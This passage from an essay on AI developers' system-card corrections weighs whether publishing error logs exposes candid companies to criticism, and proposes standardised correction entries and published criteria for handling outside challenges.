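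The hardest objection to answer is that corrections make the most candid companies easier to criticize. The mistakes in Anthropic's system cards are easy to list largely because Anthropic logs them. A developer that publishes a short card and never corrects it gives critics much less to attack, however many errors the card contains. A headline about 251 changed sentences would sound alarming even though the changes were mostly formatting.

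Silence is also risky. OpenAI's edits became a news story partly because it had not announced them. Scientists who report their own errors don't seem to lose citations to their earlier work, though that is only loosely comparable. Candid companies would be better protected if customers and regulators expected the same kind of log from every developer. Each entry could state who found the error, how long it had stood and whether it changed a conclusion. A company that finds its own mistakes within days would then look better than one whose mistakes journalists find.

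Rivals or campaigners could also flood a developer with baseless challenges through a form like the one Dhar and colleagues propose. Published criteria would let the developer reject these quickly. When it rejects a serious challenge, it should publish its reasons so that outsiders can check whether it dismissed a real error.
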